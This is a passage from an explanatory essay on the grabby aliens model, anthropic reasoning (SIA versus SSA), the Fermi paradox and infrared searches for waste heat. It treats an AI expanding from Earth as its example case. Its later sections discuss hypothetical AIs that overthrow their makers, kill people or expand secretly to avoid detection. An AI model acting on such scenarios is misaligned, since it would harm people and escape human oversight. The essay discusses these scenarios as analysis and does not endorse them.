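Kipping also objected that the number of hard steps need not be the same on every planet. Hanson replied that steps vary so much in difficulty that one number of steps is probably far more likely than any other, even if there are many routes to intelligence. That is plausible, but it does not show that the number is 6.

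### Small, long-lived stars

The earliness puzzle depends on planets around small stars, because these last for hundreds of billions or trillions of years. Kipping's preferred solution is that creatures like humans cannot develop there. Small stars produce strong flares, and their habitable planets often keep the same side facing the star. These planets may also lose their atmospheres early or get too little ultraviolet light when life might be starting.

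Hanson and colleagues tested whether such handicaps would remove the puzzle. In one test they weighted stars by the cube of their mass, so a star with a tenth of the Sun's mass counted a thousandth as much. Humanity was still in the earliest 1% if n was above 1.5 and some planets lasted for more than a trillion years. Removing the puzzle would require ruling out small stars almost completely. They thought this was too strict because many planets seem to be covered by oceans, which would protect life from most of these problems. But nobody knows whether a technological civilization could arise on an ocean world.

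Tristan Cook, who replicated and extended the model, challenged the inference. If long-lived planets were suitable and n were high, hardly anyone would live on a planet as young as Earth. Humans do, which is evidence that long-lived planets are not suitable or that n is low. In *Cook's Critique of Our Earliness Argument*, Hanson agreed that this follows if there is no deadline, since even with n = 1, a planet that lasts 4,000 times as long would be 4,000 times as likely to produce a civilization. He argued that a deadline removes most of this effect, because civilizations cannot arise after it, however long their planets last.

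Humanity's early appearance is evidence that grabby civilizations will soon fill the universe, that few planets stay habitable for very long, or that intelligent life had few hard steps to pass. More than one of these may be true, and the early date alone does not show which. Someone who already thought that small stars were probably barren has little reason to be surprised by the date, so it gives them little reason to believe in grabby civilizations.

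### Olson's cosmology

Olson's earlier papers show which of the results survive without hard steps. He noticed that civilizations spreading from random points have the same geometry as bubbles in a liquid that is beginning to boil. If r(t′) is the rate at which expanding civilizations appear per unit of comoving volume, and B(t′, t) is the volume that one starting at t′ would fill by time t, then the share of the universe that is still empty is

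g(t) = exp[−∫ r(t′) · B(t′, t) dt′]

The integral is the average number of civilizations that would have reached a given place by time t if none had blocked another. When it equals 1, about 37% of the universe is still empty, and when it equals 5, less than 1% is.

The main difference is the rate at which civilizations appear. *On the visible size and geometry of aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) makes the rate at any time proportional to the number of Earth-like planets that are then between 4.5 and 6 billion years old and have not recently suffered a devastating gamma-ray burst. This gives a planet little more time than Earth has had, so small stars get no advantage from their long lives. The result is close to what one would expect if Mills and colleagues are right that intelligence appears soon after a planet is ready for it.

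With this rate, humanity arrives only slightly before the average date even if nobody ever expands, so humanity's date can be explained without expanding civilizations. Olson used that date to estimate how common expanding civilizations could be if they exist, whereas Hanson and colleagues used it to argue that they do exist.

The two approaches agree on much of the rest. Olson (2018), in *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations*, examined 81 scenarios with different expansion speeds, rates of appearance and assumptions about how late humanity is. In nearly all of them, astronomers would have to look at least 250 million light years away before they could expect to see one galaxy-spanning civilization. When civilizations expanded at 90% of the speed of light, the expected number visible was below one no matter how far astronomers could look. The conclusion that other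 expanding civilizations are distant and probably fast therefore does not depend on hard steps, though it does assume that such civilizations exist.

### One speed for everyone

All grabby civilizations in the model expand at the same speed. Olson made the same simplification in his later papers, reasoning that any civilization determined to expand will probably run into the same practical limits to technology. Hanson and colleagues added that competition within a civilization would favour its fastest settlers.

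If speeds differed, faster civilizations would take more space. For example, if two civilizations started at the same time and expanded at 80% and 50% of the speed of light, the faster one would cover 62% of the distance between them before they met. Slower civilizations would also be easier to see, so the absence of visible civilizations would mainly rule out slow ones that are large and fairly close. Olson's original model allowed for several speeds and kinds of behaviour, but each extra kind needs its own rate of appearance, and there is no evidence for estimating these rates. For an AI from Earth, differences in speed could greatly increase or reduce V, because it would lose space to faster neighbours and gain space from slower ones.

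Loeb objected that travel at such speeds would require unrealistic amounts of energy and shielding. Hanson answered that there are already promising designs for travel at 15% of the speed of light, and that these civilizations could be millions or billions of years more advanced. Armstrong and Sandberg's calculations also suggest that energy would not be the main obstacle, although dust might be.

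Kipping had a different objection, that if the aliens move at nearly the speed of light, no experiment could show that they are not there. Hanson said he did not understand this, because people would eventually see the aliens and would learn much sooner how fast human ships could go. His reply only partly answers Kipping. Learning that fast ships are possible would make the model more plausible, and learning that they are impossible would count heavily against it, but neither finding would show whether the aliens exist. Until the aliens became visible, people would see the same empty sky whether fast aliens were approaching or there were none.

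### Is today a typical date?

The precise estimates of contact times and territory depend most on the assumption that today is a typical date for a grabby civilization to start. *Re Hanson's Grabby Aliens* objects that humanity is not a natural unit to sample at random, because individuals are the ones who find themselves alive at a certain date, and some civilizations have vastly more individuals than others. A grabby civilization that filled billions of galaxies would contain nearly all individuals, yet the model leaves its inhabitants out of the sample and counts each civilization once, at its start. That choice makes sense for estimating when civilizations begin in empty space, but other choices lead to different answers.

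The assumption matters so much because it is unusual for a universe to be about half full. Kipping (2026), in *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, shows this with a model that has no hard steps and does not use the date humanity appeared. In his model, every galaxy has the same constant chance of launching an expansion, starting 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang. If expansions travel at a tenth of the speed of light, half of the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever launched an expansion. At nearly the speed of light, one in a billion would be enough.

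In this model, the share of the universe that is full today is 1 − exp(−kλ), where λ is the launch rate and k depends on the speed and the starting date. If a given launch rate leaves the universe half full, a rate ten times higher would make it 99.9% full, and a rate ten times lower would make it 7% full. Nobody can estimate the launch rate from biology to within a factor of a million. Without some further argument, it would be a coincidence if the rate fell in the narrow range that leaves the universe neither nearly empty nor nearly full.

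Hanson and colleagues also argue from the date at which humanity appeared. Kipping notes that giving extra weight to universes with more observers also favours a universe that is about 63% full, because civilizations arise often there but still have room to appear. Without either kind of reasoning, the launch rate could just as well be thousands of times lower than the grabby aliens model implies. An AI leaving Earth might then meet no one before the expansion of space put the remaining galaxies out of reach.

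## How common other civilizations are under different anthropic assumptions

*Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (Sandberg, Drexler and Ord, 2018) showed that an empty universe is unsurprising, given how little biologists know about the origins of life and intelligence. Other researchers have asked whether humanity's own existence is evidence that civilizations are common. Depending on how they treat that evidence, they are either almost certain that other expanding civilizations exist or fairly confident that none are within reach.

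### Multiplying ranges instead of best guesses

Estimates of the number of civilizations usually start from the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors to give the number of detectable civilizations in the Milky Way. The factors include the rate at which stars form, the share of habitable planets where life begins and the number of years a civilization stays detectable. Most people who use the equation enter a single best guess for each factor. Sandberg and colleagues argued that the Fermi paradox arises from treating these guesses as certain.

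They illustrated this with nine made-up factors whose product is the chance that a star has a civilization. Each factor could be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, so the best guess for each is 0.1, and the product of these guesses is one in a billion. With those guesses, a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100 civilizations, and the chance that it has none is about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴. But if one repeatedly draws all nine factors at random from their ranges, 21% of the resulting galaxies are empty. The average expected number is still 100, but a minority of draws with very high products pulls it up, and half of the draws give an expected number below about nine.

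Sandberg and colleagues measured the uncertainty in the real equation both by recombining published guesses at random and by making their own estimates from the underlying science. The origin of life was by far the most uncertain factor. It depends on how long the right conditions last, how much of the planet has them, and how often the necessary molecules come together by chance, a rate that may fall exponentially with their size. Sandberg and colleagues therefore gave the number of origins of life per habitable planet a median of one and a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude.

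| Basis of the estimate | Chance that humanity is alone in the Milky Way | Chance that it is alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| Published guesses, recombined | 30% | 10% |
| Scientific uncertainty | 52% | 38% |
| The same, after finding nothing around 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| The same, given that nobody has settled this part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

The figure of 50 orders of magnitude is a judgement, and someone who thought the origin of life was much better understood would get a different answer. But the result does not depend on pessimism about the typical planet, since raising the median by ten orders of magnitude hardly changes it when the range extends far below that. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, there is a 32% chance that humanity is alone in the observable universe.

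The Drake equation counts civilizations that are detectable now, while the recovered share f also depends on those that start later. But if life is so rare that the whole observable universe is empty today, later civilizations are unlikely to fill much of V either.

### A crowded universe and a nearly empty one

These calculations do not treat humanity's existence as evidence about how common civilizations are. Whether they should is a question for anthropics, the study of what people can infer from their own existence.

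Suppose a fair coin toss determined which of two universes exists. The crowded one has 1,000 civilizations whose members all see exactly what humans see, and the nearly empty one has only one such civilization. How likely is it that humanity lives in the crowded one?

Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), we should reason as if we were randomly selected from the observers who actually exist in our reference class, the group we count as relevantly like ourselves. In this example, every observer in either universe would see the same thing, so seeing it favours neither universe and the probability stays at 50%.

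The self-indication assumption (SIA) is the rule that our existence favours hypotheses on which more observers like us exist. It weights the probability of each possible universe by the number of such observers it contains. If a crowded universe and a sparse one start out equally likely, and the crowded one contains 1,000 times as many observers like us, the odds become 1,000 to 1 in favour of the crowded universe, and its probability rises from 50% to 99.9%.

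The case for SIA is easiest to see by imagining that someone had picked Earth in advance and then found a civilization there. Everybody would agree that this was evidence that civilizations are common, and under SIA, humanity's existence is equally strong evidence. A defender of SSA would answer that nobody picked Earth in advance, and that wherever a civilization arose, its members would find one on their own planet.

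In *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, Armstrong (2011) set this dispute aside and asked what people in such situations should do. Suppose each civilization in the example can start a project that gives each inhabitant 3 units of welfare if the universe is crowded but takes 100 from each if it is nearly empty. The civilizations have equally large populations and reason identically, so they will all make the same choice.

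Under causal decision theory, only the effects of a choice matter, and no civilization in the example affects the others. At even odds, then, a possible gain of 3 units is not worth a possible loss of 100. Under evidential decision theory, what a choice is evidence for also matters. One civilization starting the project is evidence that all its copies will too, so the possible gain is 3,000 units for every 100 at risk. Copy-weighting means giving a possible world more weight in a decision because more copies of the decider make the same choice there.

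Someone who uses SIA with causal decision theory would also start the project, because a 99.9% chance of gaining 3 outweighs a 0.1% chance of losing 100. Copy-weighting and SIA lead to the same action, although a person who only weights copies still thinks the odds are even. Using both would count the copies twice, unless each civilization counted only its own part of the result.

The choice also depends on what people value. A total utilitarian, who adds up everyone's welfare, would start the project. An average utilitarian would not, because average welfare would rise by only 3 in the crowded universe and fall by 100 in the nearly empty one. Armstrong's anthropic decision theory generalizes this. In this theory, people use the probabilities that an outsider would assign, treat their linked choices as a single choice, and apply their own values. In problems like this one, total utilitarians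 act as if SIA were true, and average utilitarians as if SSA were.

### Why the estimates meet in a narrow band

*Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox* (Finnveden 2019) applied SIA and copy-weighting to p, the share of Earth-like planets that ever produce a civilization able and willing to spread between galaxies. This share is the product of the probabilities that life begins, that life leads to a civilization, and that the civilization sends probes to other galaxies.

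Finnveden started with a prior, a probability distribution for p that ignores the empty sky and humanity's existence. For the origin of life, it has the same very wide spread that Sandberg and colleagues used, but its median is one origin per 10¹⁰⁰ planets, which made it harder to conclude that life is common. The chance that life leads to a civilization ranges from one in 1,000 to certainty, and the chance that a civilization expands ranges from one in 10,000 to certainty.

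The next step was to account for the Fermi observation. Finnveden assumed that civilizations typically take about as long to arise as humanity did, and that their probes keep up 80% of the speed of light. About 1.74 × 10¹⁶ planets were then close enough and old enough for a civilization from any of them to have reached the Milky Way by now. If N is that number, the chance that nobody has come is

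(1 − p)ᴺ ≈ e^(−pN)

This makes any p above about 10⁻¹⁵ very unlikely but has almost no effect on values below 10⁻²⁰.

SIA pushes the other way. If life and intelligence are ten times as likely to arise on a planet, a large region of the universe has ten times as many copies of humanity, so SIA gives that possibility ten times the weight. Copy-weighting does the same for a total utilitarian's decisions. Finnveden's formula gives these results for a few values of p:

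| p | Chance that nobody has reached the Milky Way | Relative number of copies | Combined weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻²⁰ | 99.98% | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 10⁻¹⁸ | 98% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10⁻¹⁷ | 84% | 1 | 0.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁶ | 18% | 10 | 1.8 |
| 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.000003% | 100 | 0.000003 |

The weight falls steadily as p gets smaller, because there are fewer copies of us, and drops sharply as p gets larger, because another civilization would almost certainly have arrived already. It peaks close to 1/N. Finnveden's median is 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷, or about one planet in 26 quadrillion, which gives a roughly even chance that another civilization would have reached the Milky Way by now.

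The prior hardly affects the result as long as it gives some weight to values in this band. When Finnveden raised the median for the origin of life from one per 10¹⁰⁰ planets to one per planet, the median of p rose only from 3.9 × 10⁻¹⁷ to 4.0 × 10⁻¹⁷.

In reply to a comment, Finnveden expressed little confidence in the exact figure because it depends heavily on how many planets form and how fast civilizations travel. Speed affects p much more than it affects how full the universe is. If probes traveled ten times as fast, they could have reached us from 1,000 times the volume, so p would have to be 1,000 times lower. But each civilization would also cover 1,000 times as much space, so the universe would be about as full as before.

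Another commenter found a case where SIA and copy-weighting disagree. Suppose that under one theory, planets almost exactly like Earth always have life and other planets never do, while under another, every planet has a 50% chance of life. SIA favours the first theory by two to one because it counts only observers in our exact circumstances. Copy-weighting also counts anyone who reasons similarly enough to us to make the same decisions, so it gives the second theory far more weight.

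### Speed and the chance of expanding

Olson (2020), in *On the Likelihood of Observing Extragalactic Civilizations*, reached a similarly narrow range by using SIA with his own model of expanding civilizations. However many orders of magnitude the prior covers, the rate at which these civilizations appear ends up uncertain by only about three orders of magnitude. At rates in this range, they eventually occupy most of the universe if they travel fast. If a perfect survey of the sky found none, the share of the universe they would be expected to fill, by his formula, would still be about 95% if they travel at half the speed of light, but only about 14% at a tenth of the speed of light.

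Olson and Ord (2022), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations on prior estimates*, let two more quantities vary: the speed of expansion v, and the chance q that a civilization at humanity's stage goes on to expand. If civilizations like humanity's appear at rate γ, the number of them that find themselves in unoccupied space today is proportional to

γ · e^(−γqv³s)

where s depends on the history of the universe. The exponential is the share of space that is still empty. If every order of magnitude of γ is equally likely at the outset, adding up over all of them gives a total proportional to 1/(qv³). SIA therefore divides the prior probability of each value of q by q, and of each value of v by v³. Low values of either leave room for more civilizations like ours.

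SIA can greatly change estimates of how fast civilizations expand. Olson and Ord imagined someone who thinks civilizations are equally likely to expand at 10% or 90% of the speed of light. After applying SIA, this person should be 99.9% confident in the lower speed. But slow civilizations would also be much easier to see, so failing to find any would undo some or all of the shift. A thorough survey of 30% of the sky that found none would reduce the confidence to 73%, and a perfect survey of the whole sky that found none would restore the original 50%. Olson and Ord left open how much of such a survey astronomers have in effect already done.

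The shift toward a low q remains even with a perfect survey, and it is bad news for humanity's own prospects of expanding. But an AI from Earth would still have as many expected neighbours, because under SIA a smaller share of civilizations expanding is offset by a larger estimated number of civilizations at humanity's stage.

### How many neighbours each assumption implies

In *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model*, a report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Cook (2022) compared anthropic assumptions using a model with eight uncertain inputs, including the number of hard steps, the longest time a planet can stay habitable and the speed of expansion. Cook weighted the possibilities by how well they fit when humanity appeared, Earth's habitable lifetime and the absence of visible grabby civilizations. To test how much the choice of prior matters, Cook used three priors that differ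 in how easily civilizations arise.

The table shows the resulting probability that humanity is alone in the observable universe. For copy-weighting, the figures are instead the weight this possibility should get in decisions.

| Assumption | Optimistic prior | Middle prior | Pessimistic prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIA | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% |
| Copy-weighting, total utilitarian | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
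| Copy-weighting, average utilitarian | 70% | 89% | 94% |
| SSA, all observers | 68% | 89% | 95% |
| SSA, only observers in civilizations that have not expanded | 64% | 85% | 92% |

The choice of anthropic assumption thus matters far more than the choice of prior. Cook also included simulated people, whom grabby civilizations might create in vast numbers, and the same assumptions still favoured neighbouring civilizations.

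Under SIA, the best-fitting of a million simulated worlds has about 7,000 grabby civilizations in a volume the size of the observable universe, or about 300 in a volume the size of the reachable universe. These civilizations expand at 80% of the speed of light and already hold about 22% of space. For a total utilitarian who weights copies, the typical number is lower, about 40 per reachable universe. One world that counts heavily in such a person's decisions has only about seven.

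The numbers differ because SIA counts only copies, while a total utilitarian also cares how much each copy can affect. An expansion from Earth would end up with only about 0.1% of the reachable universe in the world with 300 grabby civilizations, but 31% in the world with seven. Reducing Suffering similarly argues that theories on which life or intelligence rarely arises may still matter a great deal. Humanity's existence counts against these theories on the more plausible anthropic views, but much more would depend on what humanity does if they were true.

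Interaction between civilizations could change the weights again. In one of Cook's examples, neighbouring civilizations might fight over everything within reach, and the winner would take the whole region. A total utilitarian who thinks such a war is very likely should act as if there were no neighbours, while an average utilitarian who expects to gain a lot from trade should act as if there were many.

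### The presumptuous philosopher

The standard objection to SIA is a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom. Physicists have two theories of the universe that fit the evidence equally well, but one implies a trillion times as many observers. A philosopher tells them they don't need to run the experiment that would decide between the theories, because SIA makes the one with more observers a trillion times as likely. With odds that high, he may still bet on that theory even if the experiment goes against it.

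Similarly, *Presumptuous Philosopher Proves Panspermia* argues that there should be about a billion times as many civilizations if life can spread between stars, so SIA strongly favours universes in which it can. Many people would think biologists and astronomers should settle whether life can spread this way.

In estimates of the number of grabby civilizations, the Fermi observation stops SIA from favouring ever larger numbers. Olson warned that SIA is still too strong because it turns almost unlimited uncertainty into a precise estimate. He considered SIA the weakest part of his argument and would not have been greatly surprised if SSA or another rule proved more suitable for cosmology.

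Anthropic decision theory makes the presumptuous philosopher look less unreasonable. If he cares about the combined winnings of all his copies, he can bet on the theory with the larger population without thinking it more likely, because many more copies win if it is true. This removes the strange belief, but a total utilitarian would still act strangely by making bets that seem to go against the experimental evidence.

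### Which reference class?

SSA avoids the philosopher's conclusion, but its results depend on who belongs in the reference class, and there is no generally accepted way to decide this. If the class includes everyone who lives in grabby civilizations, observers like us are extremely rare in worlds those civilizations fill, so SSA counts heavily against such worlds. If it includes only people with exactly our evidence, SSA rules out worlds with no such people and doesn't change the relative odds of the rest.

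Cook argued that Hanson and colleagues used two different reference classes in the grabby aliens model. To estimate the number of hard steps, they in effect compared humanity with civilizations on planets that stay habitable for about as long as Earth, but to show that humanity is early, they compared it with civilizations on all planets. If the narrower class is used throughout, humanity is not especially early. Using the wider class throughout brings back Cook's objection that finding ourselves on a short-lived planet is evidence against the assumptions behind the earliness argument.

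Cook's own SSA results are also sensitive to long-lived planets. With a broad prior on the other inputs, and the assumption that some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years, the chance that humanity is alone fell to 59%. It fell to 40% when the only evidence about aliens was that Earth is not inside a grabby civilization's territory. Learning whether planets around small stars can support advanced life would therefore matter a great deal under SSA, whereas SIA implies many neighbours either way.

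### Infinite universes

As far as astronomers can tell, space is flat or very nearly flat, which suggests that the universe is extremely large or infinite. If it is infinite, there are infinitely many copies of humanity whether civilizations are common or rare, so comparing the totals can't show which is more likely. Finnveden and Cook both avoided this problem by counting copies in a very large but finite region. That gives a clear answer when two theories differ only in how common civilizations are, but neither author had a rigorous reason to think that the result holds in an infinite universe.

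Under total utilitarianism, if the universe already contains infinite welfare, no action changes the total, and every choice seems equally good. Cook noted that some proposed solutions make the theory more like average utilitarianism. Average utilitarians who weight copies should usually act as if they have no neighbours, so adopting one of these solutions might reverse the practical conclusion.

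### What holds under every assumption

The Fermi observation sets the upper limit on how common expanding civilizations are, so the limit is the same under SIA and SSA. If travel between galaxies is possible and expanding civilizations do not hide, it is very unlikely that more than one Earth-like planet in 10¹⁵ produces such a civilization. Early contact is also unlikely on every view. Even in the SIA scenario with 7,000 grabby civilizations per observable universe, the chance that light from one first reaches Earth in the next century is about one in 20 million.

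SIA and SSA imply different lower limits on how common expanding civilizations are. Under SIA, they are very unlikely to be much rarer than our observations of the sky allow, so neighbouring civilizations limit V, and f is substantial. Under SSA, they may be so rare that V is nearly the whole reachable universe and f is close to zero, particularly if long-lived planets are barren.

If people value galaxies in proportion to their number, as the simple model does, and also weight copies, they should usually act as if other civilizations would take much of V, even if they believe humanity is probably alone. Cook's figure of 0.2% already accounts for how much more an expansion from Earth would get without neighbours.

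## What the empty sky says about AI expansion

If AIs often overthrew their makers and spread through space, one might already have reached Earth, or astronomers might see their work in other galaxies. Neither has happened. A forum post, *Why I am not too worried about AIpocalypse*, treats this as a reason to doubt that an AI will consume the Earth. It argues that an AI that kept growing would eventually change stars in ways visible from far away, and that anything that can happen here has probably happened in countless other places. Since nobody sees such changes, it concludes that something probably stops the growth first.

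The argument's weak point is its assumption about countless other places. As one commenter replied, the sky also shows no civilizations that kept control of their AIs, so other star systems may not be like ours. The empty sky limits how many expansions could have happened. That number depends on how many civilizations reach humanity's stage and what share of them expand, whether under their own control or an AI's. If life almost never begins, the sky would be empty even if AI were extremely dangerous to the few civilizations that exist.

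### Is AI the Great Filter?

Some researchers think AI may explain why we have detected no alien civilizations. Bailey (2023) raised the possibility in *Could AI be the Great Filter?*, and the radio astronomer Michael Garrett (2024) developed a quantitative version in *Is Artificial Intelligence the great filter that makes advanced technical civilisations rare*. Garrett assumes that every technological civilization develops AI early. AI then improves much faster than spaceflight, so superintelligence arrives while the civilization still lives on one planet, where a single disaster can end it. AI-run weapons might start a nuclear war, or a superintelligence might release a deadly virus. Garrett therefore estimates that civilizations last only 100 to 200 years after they become detectable.

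With optimistic values for the other factors in the Drake equation, a new civilization appears in the Milky Way about once a century. The number present at any time is then

N ≈ 0.01 · L

where L is how many years each one lasts. If L is 100 to 200, N is only one or two, so it is no surprise that radio telescopes have found nobody.

This explains why the makers are silent, but not why their AIs are. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI stands for "unfriendly AI") gives the standard reply, quoting Hanson's remark that the disaster stopping other civilizations can't be an unfriendly superintelligence, "because that should be visible." An AI that kills its makers and then expands has passed the Great Filter, just as its makers would have if they had expanded. Only AIs that die or never expand can help explain the silence. Garrett acknowledges that machine civilizations would be especially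 well suited to spreading through the galaxy. In an article for The Conversation, he describes one way their silence could be explained, a war between AI-run militaries that destroys the AIs along with everyone else.

Such a war is possible, but something like it would have to happen almost every time. At one new civilization per century, the Milky Way would have produced tens of millions of them by now, and none could have left behind an AI that settled the galaxy. If travel between galaxies is possible, the limit is far stricter, because the Fermi observation then makes it very unlikely that more than one Earth-like planet in 10¹⁵ produces an expanding civilization. Under Garrett's optimistic values, about one suitable planet in ten produces a civilization, so no more than about one civilization in 10¹⁴ could expand. AI might well destroy many civilizations, but it is hard to see why there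 would be so few exceptions.

*The Great Filter is early, or AI is hard* argues that if an AI could easily colonize the universe, the filter must come before AI, so either humanity has already passed it or AI is very hard to build. The second option has become difficult to believe as AI on Earth has advanced. Some commenters suggested that machines may be unable to survive the trip between stars. That would explain the empty sky, but it would also confine an AI from Earth to the solar system.

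### Grace's argument that the filter is ahead

Grace (2010), in *SIA doomsday*, argued that much of the Great Filter probably still lies ahead of humanity. An AI from Earth can spread through space only if Earth passes the entire filter, so nearly all of the filter must already be behind us if that is going to happen. The self-indication assumption (SIA) counts against this because it favours hypotheses with more observers like us.

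For example, suppose that in one universe, one planet in 10¹⁸ reaches humanity's stage, and every civilization that does expands. In another, one planet in 10¹² reaches this stage, but only one civilization in a million expands. Both produce the same number of expansions, so their skies are equally empty. But the second has a million times as many civilizations like ours. If the two started out equally likely, SIA therefore makes the second a million times as likely as the first, which means an AI from Earth would almost certainly never expand.

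The argument applies equally to aligned and misaligned expansions. It lowers the probability that anything leaves Earth, but it does not show that an expansion, if one happens, is more likely to be aligned. Nor does it show that people on Earth are safe from AI, since the remaining filter could be an AI that kills everyone and then breaks down.

*SIA won't doom you* objected that Grace's model left out time, even though people know roughly how old the galaxy is and arguments about the filter depend on its age. But when Olson and Ord included the date, SIA still favoured a low chance of expanding. *Is the SIA doomsday argument wrong?* also began with an objection but ended up accepting Grace's argument.

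*The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument* raises a more serious problem. A civilization that expanded could simulate huge numbers of people with experiences like ours. If SIA counts them, it favours universes where expansion succeeds and suggests that we are probably in a simulation. It then gives no strong reason to think that civilizations outside simulations fail to expand. However, someone who cares mainly about the fate of galaxies may set aside the possibility of being in a simulation, because choices made there affect far less. For that person, Grace's argument regains much of its strength.

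Even then, it affects decisions about expansion less than the odds suggest. The second universe in the example is a million times as likely under SIA, but each civilization in it has only a millionth of the chance of expanding. These two factors cancel, so the two universes deserve equal weight in a choice that matters only if something leaves Earth.

Under SSA, the answer depends on the reference class. If the class includes AIs, SSA counts heavily against expansion, because an expansion would create so many AIs that we would be extremely unlikely to find ourselves among the humans who came before them. If it includes only humans, SSA favours an outcome in which AI soon ends human history, because our place in that history would then be fairly typical.

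### Why fast expansion is hard to see

Another response to the silence is that people should expect it even if AI expansions are common, because fast ones arrive soon after their light. If an AI started 100,000 light years away, on the far side of the Milky Way, and travelled at 99.9% of the speed of light, it would reach Earth only about 100 years after people could first see it. Nobody is left to look where an expansion has already arrived, so almost everyone who looks sees no sign of one.

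To see how much this matters, suppose that before anyone looks at the sky, the universe is equally likely to be crowded or sparse. In a crowded universe, an average of three expansions have started close enough to Earth for their light to have arrived by now. In a sparse one, civilizations are 1,000 times rarer, so the average is 0.003.

If λ is the average number of expansions and v is their speed as a fraction of the speed of light, Olson's formulas give

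chance that none has reached Earth = e^(−λv³)

chance that none is visible, if none has reached Earth = e^(−λ(1 − v³))

In the sparse universe, both chances are above 99%. The table shows them for the crowded universe, along with the probability that the universe is crowded given that astronomers find the sky empty.

| Speed, as a share of light speed | Chance that none has reached Earth | Chance that none is visible, if none has reached Earth | Probability that the universe is crowded |
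|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 69% | 7% | 7% |
| 90% | 11% | 44% | 31% |
| 99% | 5% | 91% | 48% |

At half the speed of light, the empty sky is strong evidence against the crowded universe. At 99%, it barely changes the original 50%.

The last column assumes that nothing has reached Earth, because otherwise nobody would be here. If this fact also counts as evidence, the two chances must be multiplied. Their product is e^(−λ), or about 5% at every speed, and the probability that the universe is crowded falls to 5%. SIA also takes into account that the crowded universe has 1,000 times as many civilizations at humanity's stage, which raises the probability to 98%. For expansion at 90% of the speed of light, the probability given the same empty sky is therefore 5%, 31% or 98%, depending on how one treats humanity's own existence.

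This selection effect explains why people would not see the frontier coming, but it doesn't explain why so much space would still be untouched after 13.8 billion years. A commenter on *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* pointed out that if fast expansions were common, they would have filled most of the universe long ago, and most young civilizations would have lived much earlier than humanity. If an average of 30 expansions had started within range instead of three, and they travelled at 90% of the speed of light, only about one place in three billion would still be untouched.

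Seeing an expansion would also change the estimate of V. *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* (2016) finds that if expansions can travel faster than about three quarters of the speed of light, whoever started first has an overwhelming advantage. By the time people on Earth saw such an expansion, it would already have claimed much of the space between its origin and Earth.

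### Expansion without visible change

The argument so far assumes that an expansion changes the stars it reaches. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* proposes that machines could spread without changing them. A civilization might send small probes to other stars to store backups of its knowledge and genomes, or to study living planets. Accelerating a 10-kilogram probe to 1% of the speed of light takes about as much energy as one square kilometre of collectors near Earth's orbit receives from the Sun in nine hours. One launch a year for 10,000 years would be enough to reach every star system within 100 light years. If the probes then built a few more from local material, they could fill the reachable neighbourhood within about 10 million years.

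The paper argues that sending such probes takes so few resources and is so useful that some old civilization would have done it, and that the lack of any known artefact in the solar system suggests no such civilization arose within reach. Quietness matters more for distant regions, where machines could be spreading without a visible frontier. That would make the empty sky weaker evidence that expansions are rare or fast.

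But the paper's argument that civilizations would not all stay home also counts against the idea that they would all expand quietly. The argument is that a minority with different values would be enough to start an expansion. By the same reasoning, a minority that wanted more energy would be enough to make an expansion visible. An AI with open-ended goals would have a particularly strong reason to use all the starlight it could get. It might still hide for a while, since Olson mentions that a civilization could expand secretly until late in cosmic history to avoid influencing possible competitors.

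A bolder version of the idea is that quiet expanders already hold this part of the universe. They might let life evolve undisturbed and step in only when a young civilization was about to become a rival. They might keep quiet to hide from stronger civilizations, to keep their own colonies from drifting apart, or to learn from societies that developed independently. Not every civilization would have to agree. If the first to expand across a large region was quiet, it could force newcomers and its own dissenters to stay quiet too.

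SIA favours quiet expanders because they would leave room for far more civilizations like ours than expanders that take planets apart. It even favours them over a universe where civilizations are too rare to meet. But only someone who already trusts SIA with very large updates should take quiet expansion seriously for this reason. Quiet expansion also requires a civilization to leave nearly all the available energy unused for millions or billions of years and to hold every faction to that policy, and there is no direct evidence that any has done so.

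### Searches for waste heat

Machines that collect starlight must eventually release the energy as heat. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. II* (2014) describes G-HAT, a survey that looks for this heat. Equipment near room temperature glows in the mid-infrared, so a galaxy full of it would look unusually bright in infrared and unusually dim in visible light. An early G-HAT search covered about 100,000 sources. Because ordinary dust also glows in infrared, the search could rule out only civilizations that used more than roughly half of a galaxy's starlight.

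Two newer surveys are more sensitive. Huang, Tao and Zhang (2026), in *WISE/CatWISE Constraints on Dysonian Waste-Heat Technosignatures in Nearby Galaxies*, calculated the maximum waste heat that each of 19,617 galaxies could be giving off. They concluded with 95% confidence that no more than about one nearby galaxy in 6,000 turns over 21% of a Milky Way's worth of starlight into heat at around 300 kelvin, close to room temperature. The limit depends on the sample size, because if a share x of galaxies had large civilizations, the chance that a sample of N galaxies included none would be about e^(−xN), which falls to 5% when x is 3/N. However, they left out galaxies whose colours suggested intense star formation or a feeding black hole, and a galaxy full of machines might look much the same.

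Curtis, Rowland and colleagues (2026), in *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies. V*, kept such galaxies and modelled the stars, dust and black hole in each one. They added artificial waste heat to the data to test what they could detect. They could detect civilizations using 4–5% of the starlight in old galaxies with little star formation, and about 20% in spiral galaxies. They found no such civilizations in 129 galaxies. The sample was too small to rule them out elsewhere, and up to 2.6% of galaxies could still have civilizations that use a quarter of the starlight.

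Natural objects can easily look like technology. In the galaxy M77, hot dust around the central black hole looked like machines capturing 18% of the starlight. When Curtis and colleagues excluded the centre, the estimate fell to 10%, with an error range that included zero. Searches for machines around single stars have the same problem. In *Project Hephaistos*, Zackrisson, Bik and colleagues (2026) used the James Webb Space Telescope to examine two of the candidates from a search of about five million stars. In both cases, the extra infrared light came from a galaxy far behind the star.

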